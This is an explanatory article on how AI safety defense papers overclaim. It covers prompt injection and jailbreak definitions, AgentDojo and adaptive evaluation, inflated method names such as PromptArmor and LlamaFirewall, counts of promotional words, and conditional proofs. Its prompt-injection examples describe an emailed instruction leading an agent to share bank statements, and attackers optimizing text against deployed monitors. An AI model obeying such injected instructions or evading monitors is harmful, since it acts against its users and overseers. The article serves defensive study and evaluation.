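# Inflated naming and overclaiming in AI safety defense papers

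## What a defense paper claims and how a claim can exceed its evidence

A defense paper proposes a method for making an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or an agent built on one, resist attack or misuse. An overclaim is a statement in the paper that is stronger or broader than the paper's evidence supports. It can appear in the title, in the method's name, in a theorem whose assumptions the real system does not meet, or in a test score that measures less than readers assume. A reader who believes it may give an AI system access to email or money, relying on protection that nobody has demonstrated.

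### Agents, prompt injection and jailbreaks

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that can also act through tools such as email, files or a browser. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps track of earlier turns and carries out plans over several actions. Because an agent can act, one that falls for a trick may send a file to a stranger, while a chatbot would only write a bad answer.

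OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), written for ChatGPT users, gives the example of a person who asks an agent to deal with the emails that came in overnight. One email is from an attacker and contains text meant to mislead the model into finding the person's bank statements and sharing them. If the attack works, the agent does so using access the user gave it to handle the emails. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in content an AI agent reads so that the agent acts against its user. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to language models working directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions, such as the user's request, from data, such as the attacker's email.

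In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, the owner of the same mailbox might want the assistant to write a phishing email, which its developer forbade, and reword the request until the model complies. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two attacks by whose intent the attacker overrides: the developer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. Usage varies. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack "direct" prompt injection when the end user is the attacker and "indirect" when the attacker supplies outside material that the agent processes. In work on agents, "prompt injection" alone usually means the indirect kind. The distinction matters for reading a defense paper because a filter on the user's requests does not check the attacker's email.

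### The parts of a defense paper

In most defense papers, the authors name their method, often with a word for armor or immunity, and summarize the work in an abstract, which is all that many readers will see. The body contains a threat model, a mechanism, sometimes a formal section, and a table of benchmark results.

The threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources the attacker has. For the email agent, it might describe an attacker who wants the bank statements, can send one message to the inbox, has read the defense's source code, and can first try a thousand versions of the message on a private copy. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide that grew out of work on fooling image classifiers, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense itself. They argue that without one, a claim of security is either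 impossible or trivial to refute. A threat model also protects authors, because a critic who succeeds with a kind of attack they never claimed to resist has found something useful but has not broken the defense.

The mechanism is what the method does. An in-band defense relies on a model or classifier that reads the text containing the attack. For example, the developer may put markers around outside text and tell the model to ignore instructions between them, or have a second model screen each email. An out-of-band defense enforces rules on the agent's actions from outside the model. A small program might refuse to send attachments to anyone missing from the user's address book, even if the attack has manipulated the model. In a later piece on agent design, OpenAI argued that filtering inputs is not enough and that designers should also limit the damage when some attacks succeed.

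In a formal section, the authors describe the system as a mathematical object, define a successful attack on it, and prove that under certain assumptions no such attack exists or that its probability stays below a bound. The conclusion holds for the mathematical object, but applying it to the running software requires showing that the software matches that object, usually with empirical evidence.

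### The numbers in the benchmark table

The main result in a defense paper is usually the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. This rate means little alone, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Authors therefore also report utility, the share of legitimate tasks the defended system still completes. *AutoDojo* (2026), a recent benchmark paper, separates clean utility, measured with no attack present, from utility under attack. Defenses that work by detection also have a false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags as attacks. A detector with a false positive rate of 2% that screens 200 harmless emails a day will flag about four of them.

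Many of these tables report results on AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency, and online banking. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal within each setting gives 629 security cases. Short programs then inspect the simulated mailbox or bank account to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The designers avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo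 now has over 900 combinations. A US government catalog also lists *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a version that fixes some bugs and drops some low-quality tasks.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo as a framework to which others would add new attacks, but it also includes attacks that are ready to run. The meaning of a defense's score therefore depends on whether the evaluation was static or adaptive. A static evaluation uses fixed attacks that predate the defense. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defense and adjusts to it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to do this for defenses that police an agent's actions. The attacker knows the policy and optimizes text against the deployed monitor, and the testers report how much utility the agent retains compared with an undefended one and how often the system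 has to ask the user for approval. The two kinds of evaluation can produce very different results. When Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve published defenses with adaptive attackers, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

### Why an average is not enough

Most machine learning papers report an average, such as the share of several thousand questions that a model answered correctly. That share is a fair estimate of how the model will do on similar questions, but even here people read more into averages than they support. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards and found that in more than half of the comparisons between top models, the model with the higher mean score failed at least one further test of superiority: its lead was too small to be meaningful, it didn't win on most of the tasks, or it lost its lead when a few datasets were removed.

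In security, an attacker chooses the inputs. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, so in ordinary testing the system looks the same as one that never fails. An attacker searches for the failing input and can reuse it once he finds it.

The relation between the two kinds of number is easy to write down. Let *s(i, a)* be 1 if attack *a* succeeds in test case *i* and 0 if it fails. A static test with one fixed attack *a₀* reports the average of *s(i, a₀)* over the *n* cases. The worst-case rate lets the attacker choose the best attack for each case from the set *A* of everything the threat model permits. As long as *a₀* belongs to *A*,

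$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s(i,a_0)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{a\in A} s(i,a),$$

because the largest value in a set is never smaller than the value of one member. The static figure is thus a floor under the worst-case rate and puts no ceiling on it. Nobody can usually compute the right-hand side exactly, since *A* is far too large to search, so researchers approximate it by attacking as hard as they can. A feeble search and a strong defense produce the same low number.

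In AgentDojo's first results, a generic attack on an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases and in none of the cases for one travel goal. A single overall rate hides that spread. When Debenedetti and colleagues let the attacker use the best of four phrasings for each case, the success rate rose by 10%, even though four phrasings are a very small *A*.

A defense claim also depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote, among his rules for military ciphers, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and argue that testers should assume the attacker knows how the defense works. The defender may still keep a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and outsiders cannot extract it by querying the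 system. Random numbers generated anew for each input qualify, but a fixed hidden adjustment to the model's output does not, because an attacker can work it out by comparing expected and actual outputs. Assuming an informed attacker is hardly severe for published defenses, since an attacker can learn most of what he needs from the paper.

A modest defense can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, but they acknowledge that detectors block some unsophisticated attacks and are easy to deploy. Authors can claim these benefits if they have shown them.

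### Overclaim, fraud, error and bad luck

James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present *RIGOURATE*, a system that scores how far claims in machine learning papers go beyond the paper's own evidence. Such claims are rarely outright false, so the system rates each one from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated) instead of labeling it true or false. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) similarly counts a claim as overstated when the results support only a weaker or narrower version of it. Its instructions to the automated judge add that repeating a judgment elsewhere in the paper is not evidence for it. The author checklist of NeurIPS (2022), a major machine learning conference, requires claims to match how far the results can be expected to generalize.

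Overclaiming is different from fraud. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. Falsification includes omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research. If three of ten attacks on a defense succeed, reporting only the seven failures would raise suspicion of falsification. A paper that reports all ten results but says "robust to attack" in its abstract is overclaiming, which any reader can detect by checking the table.

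In an honest error, the evidence itself is wrong. If a bug in the scoring program turns an attack success rate of 20% into 2%, an abstract that reports 2% matches the table but is still false. Readers can't find this error by comparing the abstract with the table, so someone has to check the scoring code.

A claim can be justified by its evidence and still prove false later. Suppose a team attacks its own defense for months with full knowledge of the design, reports everything it tried, and concludes that the defense probably withstands attackers with the same budget. A year later, someone with that budget breaks it using a method nobody had thought of. The conclusion was wrong, but it wasn't an overclaim, because the evidence at the time supported it. In contrast, a sweeping claim based on one weak experiment is an overclaim even if every later test confirms it. Whether a claim is an overclaim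 depends on the evidence offered for it, so a later attack can expose an overclaim but can't turn a justified claim into one.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical paper, the abstract claims that "Aegis provably eliminates prompt injection." Aegis uses a classifier to screen everything an email agent reads and remove instructions from strangers. The paper proves that if the classifier labels every passage correctly, no stranger's instruction reaches the model. It also includes a test on AgentDojo's 629 cases, with one underlying model and one of the built-in attacks. It accurately reports that the attack success rate falls from 40% to 0% and the share of tasks completed falls from 70% to 62%.

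In Greek myth the aegis is the protective gear of Zeus and Athena, so a reader who knows the word will expect a defense named Aegis to give general protection. No single experiment could justify that expectation. The paper would need good results across the range of agents and attackers that a buyer is likely to meet, or else a plain statement beside the name of what the method does not cover.

The word "provably" requires a theorem about the system people will run. Aegis has a theorem, but it assumes that the classifier never errs, which is most of what readers wanted shown. To justify the word, Aegis would have to show that this assumption holds for the actual classifier, including on text that an attacker wrote to deceive it. The proof would also have to define prompt injection as readers understand it.

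"Eliminates" means that no permitted attack ever succeeds, which testing cannot establish. Even if the 629 cases were independent random draws, which they are not, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 0.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation also covers only the kinds of attack tested. An adaptive evaluation that failed to break Aegis would be much better evidence, but it would support "resisted" rather than "eliminates". Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's position that some attacks on AI browsers are likely here to stay, so a paper claiming to eliminate them needs strong evidence.

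The sentence doesn't specify an agent, model, attacker or type of injection, so it reads as a claim about all of them. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares existing benchmarks along nine dimensions and finds that they differ substantially in how attacks work and which behaviors they test, so a result on one does not establish coverage of the rest. Chhabra and colleagues describe instructions hidden in images and audio, which a text classifier does not read. OpenAI's explanation for users includes an apartment listing that gets an agent to recommend it over better ones. A listing could do that with false statements and no recognizable instruction. To support the unlimited claim, a paper would have to test cases like these on several models and kinds of agent.

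The invented results support roughly this claim: "On AgentDojo, with one model and one built-in attack, Aegis lowered the attack success rate from 40% to 0% and task completion from 70% to 62%; we did not test attackers who know the defense." A separate sentence could then state the theorem, including its assumption about the classifier.

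## Names and promotional language: the criticism and the counts

Readers of the invented Aegis paper would expect general protection partly because of its name, although the paper makes no checkable claim to provide it. AI researchers have criticized names of this kind since at least 1976. More recently, several teams have counted promotional words and acronyms in millions of abstracts. Those counts cover words such as "novel" and "robust" rather than the names of methods, so they are only partly relevant to the older criticism.

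### Wishful mnemonics and suggestive definitions

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained about researchers who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called these names "wishful mnemonics", a mnemonic being a label that reminds a programmer what a piece of code does. He objected that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND assumes what he is supposed to show. In a passage quoted at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), McDermott warned that such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He proposed calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

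Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, divide the misuse of language into three kinds. A suggestive definition is a newly coined technical term with everyday connotations that its authors never argue for, such as "curiosity" and "fear" for training techniques, or "the consciousness prior" for a proposed model component. An overloaded term already has a precise technical meaning, but authors use it for something else. "Deconvolution" formally means reversing a mathematical operation called convolution, but many deep learning papers use it for a different operation. A suitcase word, a term they take from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, has several meanings. "Generalization" can mean doing well on new data of the same kind as the training data or doing well outside the laboratory, and a reader who confuses the two will overestimate the system.

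According to Lipton and Steinhardt, these habits can hide a lack of progress, because researchers can give the name of an unsolved problem to an easier one. "Reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge for AI and came to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets. They also point to fairness research, where authors used legal terms such as "disparate impact" to name simple equations, giving policymakers the impression that fairness was easy to build in. Such names are hard to undo because, once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later authors confuse some readers whether they keep it or replace it.

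Mitchell extends the criticism to benchmarks, which researchers often name after the skill they hope to measure. After machines outscored humans on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell argues that those benchmarks test narrow versions of the skills in their names, and that a program can do well on many of them by exploiting statistical shortcuts. A defense paper can therefore mislead through the name of its benchmark as well as the name of its method.

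These essays rely on chosen examples. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote theirs for a workshop on debates in machine learning and say it is not a balanced account. Their examples include their own papers, and most of the others come from established researchers they admire, because they wanted to avoid singling out students. The examples are good evidence that the habits occur even in strong work, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

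### Strategic polysemy

Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) distinguish innocent polysemy from strategic polysemy, in which a speaker benefits from two meanings at once. They coin "glosslighting" for one form of strategic polysemy. The speaker uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, the audience understands it in the familiar sense, and the speaker can fall back on the technical one when challenged.

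One of LaCroix and colleagues' examples is "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", which popularized a method in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Despite its title, the paper leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues make similar points about "hallucination", "introspection", "alignment" and "agent", though they grant that "agent" has a long and legitimate technical history.

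They don't require intent to deceive. They count polysemy as strategic if the misleading effect is foreseeable and institutions reward it, even when the speaker sincerely means only the narrow sense. Critics therefore don't have to guess at motives, but the charge is also easy to bring, since a critic can foresee some lay misreading of almost any borrowed word. To fault a particular defense paper on these grounds, a critic should also show where the paper relies on the broad meaning, for instance in a sentence that recommends the defense for uses it was never tested for.

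The critics disagree about whether a caveat makes a misleading name acceptable. Lipton and Steinhardt accept suggestive language when authors qualify it properly. LaCroix and colleagues hold that authors remain responsible for misreadings they could foresee, even if they add scare quotes or footnotes. One of Lipton and Steinhardt's own examples supports the stricter view, since many people see only the name and not the caveat. A careful paper limited its claim of human-level performance to one image classification task, but popular articles still said that image classifiers surpass human abilities.

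### The argument applied to defenses

Put in premises, the case against a suggestive name for a defense runs as follows.

1. The name has a meaning outside the paper, and that meaning includes some property, such as stopping every attack of a certain kind.
2. Some readers will assume that the defense has this property.
3. The evidence in the paper does not show the property.
4. Therefore some readers will believe more than the evidence supports, even if every sentence in the paper is accurate.

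A dictionary or a textbook can settle the first premise, and the paper itself can settle the third. The second is a claim about readers, which the critics support with headlines and anecdotes rather than experiments. It also varies most with the audience, since a security engineer and a journalist will not assume the same things about a product called a firewall.

The argument applies more strongly to some real names than to others. PromptArmor, a 2025 defense, uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions in outside text before the agent reads it. It protects the agent only when the screening model recognizes the attack. The name doesn't convey this condition, because physical armor works without having to identify the weapon.

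Circuit Breakers, a training method from 2024, alters a model to divert the internal activity that leads to harmful output, so that the output breaks down. The name fits in that the method interrupts a process already under way instead of judging the user's request. But a household circuit breaker trips at a rated current, whatever appliance caused the overload. The training method relies on examples of harmful text, and a reader who trusts the analogy will assume that it also stops harmful output unlike those examples, which has to be tested by experiment.

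The "firewall" in Meta's LlamaFirewall is an overloaded term. A traditional network firewall enforces explicit rules about which traffic may pass, and an administrator can read those rules. LlamaFirewall combines a classifier for jailbreaks and injections, a model that inspects the agent's reasoning for signs of manipulation, and a scanner for insecure code. The first two make learned judgments about text, and an attacker can try to mislead them. But network firewalls also let through attacks hidden in permitted traffic. Specialists know this, so they would be less likely than others to read "firewall" as a guarantee.

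Spotlighting, from researchers at Microsoft, marks or encodes outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. The criticism of inflated names barely applies here. A spotlight makes things easier to see but doesn't block them, so the name describes what the method does, whereas "armor" describes the result its designers hope for.

### Names as handles

One defense of these names is that people need something short to call a method, and specialists know that an "armor" made of software is not armor. Mitchell considers the same defense of words like "read" and "think". She answers that the shorthand misleads the public and journalists, and that it can also shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing. Her claim about experts is harder to support than her claim about the public and journalists, and she has no direct evidence for it.

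Familiar words can also help research. LaCroix and colleagues describe how early work on animal learning influenced algorithms that learn from reward, and how neuroscientists later used those algorithms to explain what dopamine neurons do. Shared words such as "reward" helped the two fields learn from each other. A code such as G0034 is hard to remember and doesn't describe what the method does. A literature full of such codes would be hard to read, and McDermott's advice is more useful as a private discipline than as a naming rule.

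Some borrowed terms make a paper easier to check because they have defined requirements, which "armor" does not. "Reference monitor" comes from computer security. A 1972 report by James Anderson for the US Air Force said that such a component must check every attempt to use a protected resource, be tamperproof, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. Authors who say that their agent has a reference monitor take on all of these requirements, and a reviewer can look for a tool call that bypasses it.

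The benefit disappears if authors use the term without meeting its requirements. Suppose a large language model approves or rejects each of an agent's actions, and the authors call this model a reference monitor. The model may well check every action, but nobody can analyze it completely. The name would then be an overloaded term in Lipton and Steinhardt's sense, and a more damaging one than "armor", because it would mislead security specialists.

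### The substitution test

Readers can use McDermott's remedy to test a defense paper. In the title, abstract and conclusion, they replace the method's name, and any word that gets its force from the name, with G0034. They then check what claim remains in each sentence and where the paper supports it.

Three invented sentences show the effect of replacing a defense's name with G0034. "With a firewall in place, agents can browse the web safely" sounds reasonable because people already associate firewalls with safety. When it becomes "With G0034 in place, agents can browse the web safely", that association is gone, and the reader will want to know what G0034 does and how anyone established that browsing is safe. "Our shield lowered the attack success rate from 40% to 5% on this benchmark" loses nothing when G0034 replaces "our shield", because the claim rests on the numbers. "A reference monitor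 controls the agent" becomes nearly empty, but the authors can restore its meaning by writing that G0034 checks every tool call, that the agent cannot alter it, and that it consists of 400 lines of code. If they cannot write such a description, the term "reference monitor" was unsupported.

Benchmark names can also be replaced with neutral codes. A paper that reports a 2% attack success rate on "G0035" has to explain which attacks and tasks G0035 contains so that readers can interpret the result.

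The test removes only the effect of the name. "G0034 provably eliminates prompt injection" is as strong a claim as the sentence about Aegis, because the overclaiming is in the words "provably" and "eliminates". The result also depends on what a word suggests to the reader, so two careful readers may disagree about "firewall".

### Counts of promotional words

Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that the habits they described were becoming more common, but labeled this speculation. Later researchers have counted words in large collections of abstracts. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) analyzed the titles and abstracts of 24,772 NeurIPS papers from 1987 to 2024. They compared these with about 2.8 million arXiv preprints and 24.5 million biomedical records from PubMed, and used the results to argue for writing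 rules at NeurIPS.

They measured "sensational language" by counting words from a published list that groups promotional terms by the quality they describe, such as importance, novelty, rigor or scale. The rate in NeurIPS abstracts rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, or a little under one additional promotional word in a 150-word abstract. Novelty words rose to about 2.2 times their 2015 rate and scale words to about 3 times, while rigor words rose less. The rate rose more slowly in preprints outside machine learning.

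Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, found a similar trend on a wider scale. They counted uses of 139 "hype terms" in the abstracts of almost 17 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024, drawn from the Semantic Scholar database and sorted into 23 fields. Adjusted for abstract length, use of these terms rose in every field. Business had the highest rate for most of the period, but computer science has since overtaken it. McDermott ended his 1976 article by professing his faith that other fields would turn out to have faults as bad as those of AI. On this one measure, the rates in other fields are rising but remain below that of computer science.

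Comparing the level of hype between fields is risky, however, because the same word can mean different things in each. The 139 terms include "robust", "key", "effective" and "first". In security research, a "robust" model is one that withstands attack, and a "key" is often the secret in a cipher. An abstract stating that a "robust" classifier is not "robust" would score two hype terms for a negative result. A field that starts to publish more about robustness will show rising hype even if its authors promote their work no more than before. Some of the increase in words about scale may also reflect the enormous growth of models and datasets between 2015 and 2024.

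Word counts also do not show whether the evidence supports a claim. Rangarajan and Krishnan describe their categories as language that overstates certainty or significance beyond what the evidence warrants, but their program reads only titles and abstracts and cannot compare a word with a result. A listed word such as "novel" may be accurate, and an abstract can overclaim without using any listed word. For example, "Aegis provably eliminates prompt injection" does not contain "novel", "robust" or "groundbreaking". When Rangarajan and Krishnan ran the program on their own abstract, it scored zero on sensational language, although they argue forcefully there for a contested position.

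Neither study gives a separate figure for security papers, so their results don't show whether defense papers are more promotional than others. Rangarajan and Krishnan sorted preprints by primary category and did not count cryptography and security as machine learning, so defense papers filed there went into the comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues sampled only articles tagged as journal papers, but machine learning and security researchers publish much of their work at conferences.

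### Counts of acronyms

Many machine learning methods have acronyms for names, and acronyms have spread much faster than promotional words. Rangarajan and Krishnan found 0.33 acronyms per 100 words in NeurIPS titles in 1987 and 3.21 in 2024. If every title had ten words, that would be a rise from about one acronym in every thirty titles to one in every three.

The 2024 level is not unusual. Biomedical titles had 2.53 acronyms per 100 words that year, and biomedical abstracts contain more acronyms than NeurIPS abstracts do. But NeurIPS authors reuse acronyms less often. Of the 12,206 different acronyms in NeurIPS abstracts, about 32% occurred only once and about 89% fewer than ten times, compared with 79% in an earlier study of science as a whole. Medical researchers share abbreviations such as RCT (randomized controlled trial), while most machine learning acronyms appear only in the paper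 or small group of papers that introduced them.

The size of the collections could explain part of that gap, since an acronym is less likely to reach ten uses in 25,000 abstracts than in many millions. Size is unlikely to explain all of it, because the machine learning preprints contain over nine times as many different acronyms as the NeurIPS papers, and 88% of the preprint acronyms also occurred fewer than ten times.

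These figures are a poor measure of suggestive naming. The program counts a word as an acronym if it has at least two capital letters and at least as many capitals as lowercase letters and digits combined, so it misses PromptArmor, LlamaFirewall, Circuit Breakers and Spotlighting. It does count neutral abbreviations such as LLM (large language model), and it doesn't distinguish an acronym that spells an impressive word, such as SHIELD, from one that spells nothing. The problem McDermott described applies only to acronyms that spell impressive words. An acronym that spells nothing takes some effort to remember, but it is close to the meaningless label he recommended.

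### Language models and the value of polished prose

Both teams saw promotional language rise faster after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and both suspect AI writing tools. Cunningham and colleagues identified 300 words that occur far more often in AI-generated abstracts than in human ones, among them "delve", "intricacies" and "groundbreaking", and scored recent papers by how many of these words they contained. In computer science, mathematics, medicine and physics, the quarter of papers with the most such words had about 30% more hype terms than the quarter with the fewest.

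This is a correlation, and it has at least two explanations besides the AI tools. Authors who like to promote their work may also be quicker to use AI. A word such as "groundbreaking" is itself promotional, so the two scores may partly measure the same thing. The tools cannot have started the trend, because hype terms had been increasing for two decades before ChatGPT. Rangarajan and Krishnan argue that growth in the number of papers is not the cause either, since other preprint categories grew at comparable rates without the same change in style. The remaining possible causes are competition for attention, shifts in subject matter and imitation, and neither study separates them.

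Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, asked whether elaborate writing still tells a reader anything about the quality of the research. They used 2.1 million preprints from three servers and estimated from the wording of each abstract whether its authors had used a language model. To measure complexity they reversed the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends only on the length of words and sentences:

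$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 84.6\,W - 1.015\,S,$$

where *W* is the average number of syllables per word and *S* the average number of words per sentence. A text with 1.94 syllables per word and 22 words per sentence scores about 20, which is very hard to read. As a stand-in for quality, they checked whether each preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

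Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI assistance, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The researchers found the same reversal for promotional language. Their sample excluded core AI fields, so their second test is more relevant to defense papers. In that test, they used reviewers' scores to measure the quality of all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, and again found the reversal for writing complexity.

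Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. Their data fit that conclusion but don't establish it, and they acknowledge that the study can't identify causes. Reviewers may have marked down papers because the prose looked machine-made, and weaker researchers may have turned to AI more often. It is also unclear whether complex prose was a sign of quality before AI writing tools. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that the most cited tenth of NeurIPS papers were slightly easier to read than the least cited tenth, with average scores of 20.8 and 18.7. It is safer to conclude that polish and confident wording are poor evidence of either strong or weak research.

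arXiv founder Paul Ginsparg told Singh (2025), who studies how AI changes scientific work, that moderators used to spot a hopeless submission at a glance. Now, he said, an abstract can look reasonable, and only someone who follows the argument notices that the paper never returns to its grand claims. Ginsparg's account is firsthand, but it doesn't independently confirm the study, because he is one of its authors.

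### Comparing claims with the evidence

Finding overclaims, rather than promotional words, requires comparing each claim with the results. RIGOURATE, a scoring system by James and colleagues, attempts to do this automatically. A panel of eight language models extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS. For each claim, the models searched the rest of the paper for relevant passages, tables and figures, then scored how far the wording went beyond that evidence. The models were then given the paper's reviews and scored each claim again, which made the scores slightly more critical on average.

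In one demonstration, the researchers kept the evidence fixed and changed only the wording. The original paper had observed that certain internal representations of sentences move toward a central point during training. A version beginning "our observations suggest" scored 0.1, close to the well-stated end of the scale. A version that called the movement "consistent" and said that it "clarifies" some regions scored 0.6. A version that said "we formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained observations and no proof. That version has none of the usual promotional adjectives, so counting them would have missed the worst overstatement.

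Two human evaluators rated 30 of the claims, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic scores (0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Thirty is a small sample from a collection of over 10,000. The collection is also a poor basis for estimating how common overclaiming is, because James and colleagues kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score. They did this to get more reliable training data, but it may well have excluded the papers with contested claims.

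*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* gives another reason for caution about automatic judges. The researchers had a language model label claims as supported or overstated using only a summary of each paper's methods and results. Two doctoral students checked a sample and agreed with nine of the twelve "supported" labels and none of the twelve "overstated" labels. The researchers discarded the labels and had people read the full papers instead. RIGOURATE works from passages of the paper itself, which should help, but a person still needs to check any automatic accusation of overclaiming.

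That study was mainly about how language models change authors' claims. The researchers asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When asked only to polish the text, none of the models added qualifications that the original paragraph did not support. When asked to make the paragraph hold up under peer review, newer GPT models added many. The newest one tested, GPT-6-astra, also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, while no other model retracted more than 1%.

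Many of the retractions were justified. Two other doctoral students compared some of GPT-6-astra's revisions with the full papers, focusing on claims the model appeared to have withdrawn when asked to address reviewers' likely concerns. Both students found 20 of the changed claims to be overstated or contradicted by the paper's results, and they considered all 20 changes warranted. None of the retractions they both identified involved a claim that both thought was well supported. The added qualifications were less useful. The students examined 60 of these from three models, and both judged 36 to be redundant and 16 to be warranted.

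The link between AI assistance and hype in the earlier counts may not last, because those counts end in 2024 and the cautious behavior becomes clear only with GPT-5.5 and later models. The effect will also depend on what authors ask for. Those who ask for a check of their claims may get a more modest abstract, while a request for better English will probably produce smoother sentences with the same overclaims.

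Cautious wording can be as unconnected to the evidence as hype. Two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points on a ten-point scale when the researchers deleted only the unsupported qualifications from the revised paragraphs. Four doctoral students found GPT-6-astra's cautious versions harder to follow than the versions it had only polished, and thought the authors seemed less sure of what they were saying.

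## Formal models and proofs: what a theorem about a defense establishes

A theorem is better evidence than confident wording because a trained reader can check it step by step, and no later experiment can overturn it if it is correct. But showing that a defense protects a real mailbox takes several further steps, and many defense papers with proofs cover only some of them.

### The chain from theorem to protection

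Suppose a team proves that its email agent is secure. The proof protects a user only if five conditions hold.

1. The definition of "secure" matches what the user cares about. If it covers only attachments sent to strangers, an attack that deletes the whole mailbox does not count as a breach.
2. The assumptions are true. The team may have assumed that a classifier never errs, or that the attacker cannot edit the address book.
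3. The proof is correct, so the conclusion follows from the definition and the assumptions.
4. The code matches the mathematical model. The model may have one function that sends mail, while the program has a second one that forwards calendar invitations.
5. The deployment matches the code the team analyzed. A customer may connect a new tool, switch off a rule that blocks too much, or let one agent give orders to another.

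Proof assistants such as Lean check each step of a proof mechanically, which leaves little doubt that the proof is correct. They can also help show that software matches its model, if programmers write it in the same language as the proof. They can't check whether the formal definition describes what the user needs.

### A correct theorem with little content

Let *A* be the set of actions an agent can take, and let *U* be the set of unsafe actions in *A*. A checker *c* marks each action "allow" or "block", and the system carries out only the actions marked "allow".

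*Assumption.* For every *a* in *U*, *c(a)* = block.

*Theorem.* The system never carries out an action in *U*.

*Proof.* Suppose the system carried out some *a* in *U*. Then *c(a)* = allow, because the system carries out only what *c* allows. But *c(a)* = block by assumption, which is a contradiction.

The proof is correct, and it holds however intelligent the attacker is. But it assumes that the checker recognizes every unsafe action, which is what readers most wanted proved. The theorem in the invented Aegis paper has the same problem. Adding a state machine and an induction over the number of steps would not remove the assumption.

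A conditional theorem is valuable when its assumption is easier to check than its conclusion. Some theorems in cryptography show that anyone who breaks a certain cipher could also factor large numbers quickly. Mathematicians have long looked for a fast way to do that without finding one, which is evidence for the assumption that factoring is hard. A theorem about an email agent might assume that a short program looks up every recipient in the address book. An engineer can confirm this by reading the program, but nobody can confirm in the same way that a classifier recognizes every malicious sentence.

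Authors who can't justify a perfect checker can assume a measured error rate instead. If the checker misses each attack independently with probability *p*, an attacker who tries *k* times gets through at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63%. This theorem makes the defense look weaker, but it is more useful because testers can estimate *p*. Its assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful, since an attacker can learn from failed ones.

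Lipton and Steinhardt explain why papers are published with theorems that have little bearing on their claims. Early in his doctorate, Lipton heard from an experienced postdoc that a paper needed more equations. The postdoc was describing how reviewing works, not approving of it. In an experiment by Kimmo Eriksson, adding a meaningless equation to research abstracts raised some readers' ratings of them. Lipton and Steinhardt borrow the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer for writing that mixes formal and informal statements without making clear how they are related. Vague definitions in such writing hide problems in the theory, and the appearance of depth makes weak arguments in the prose seem stronger.

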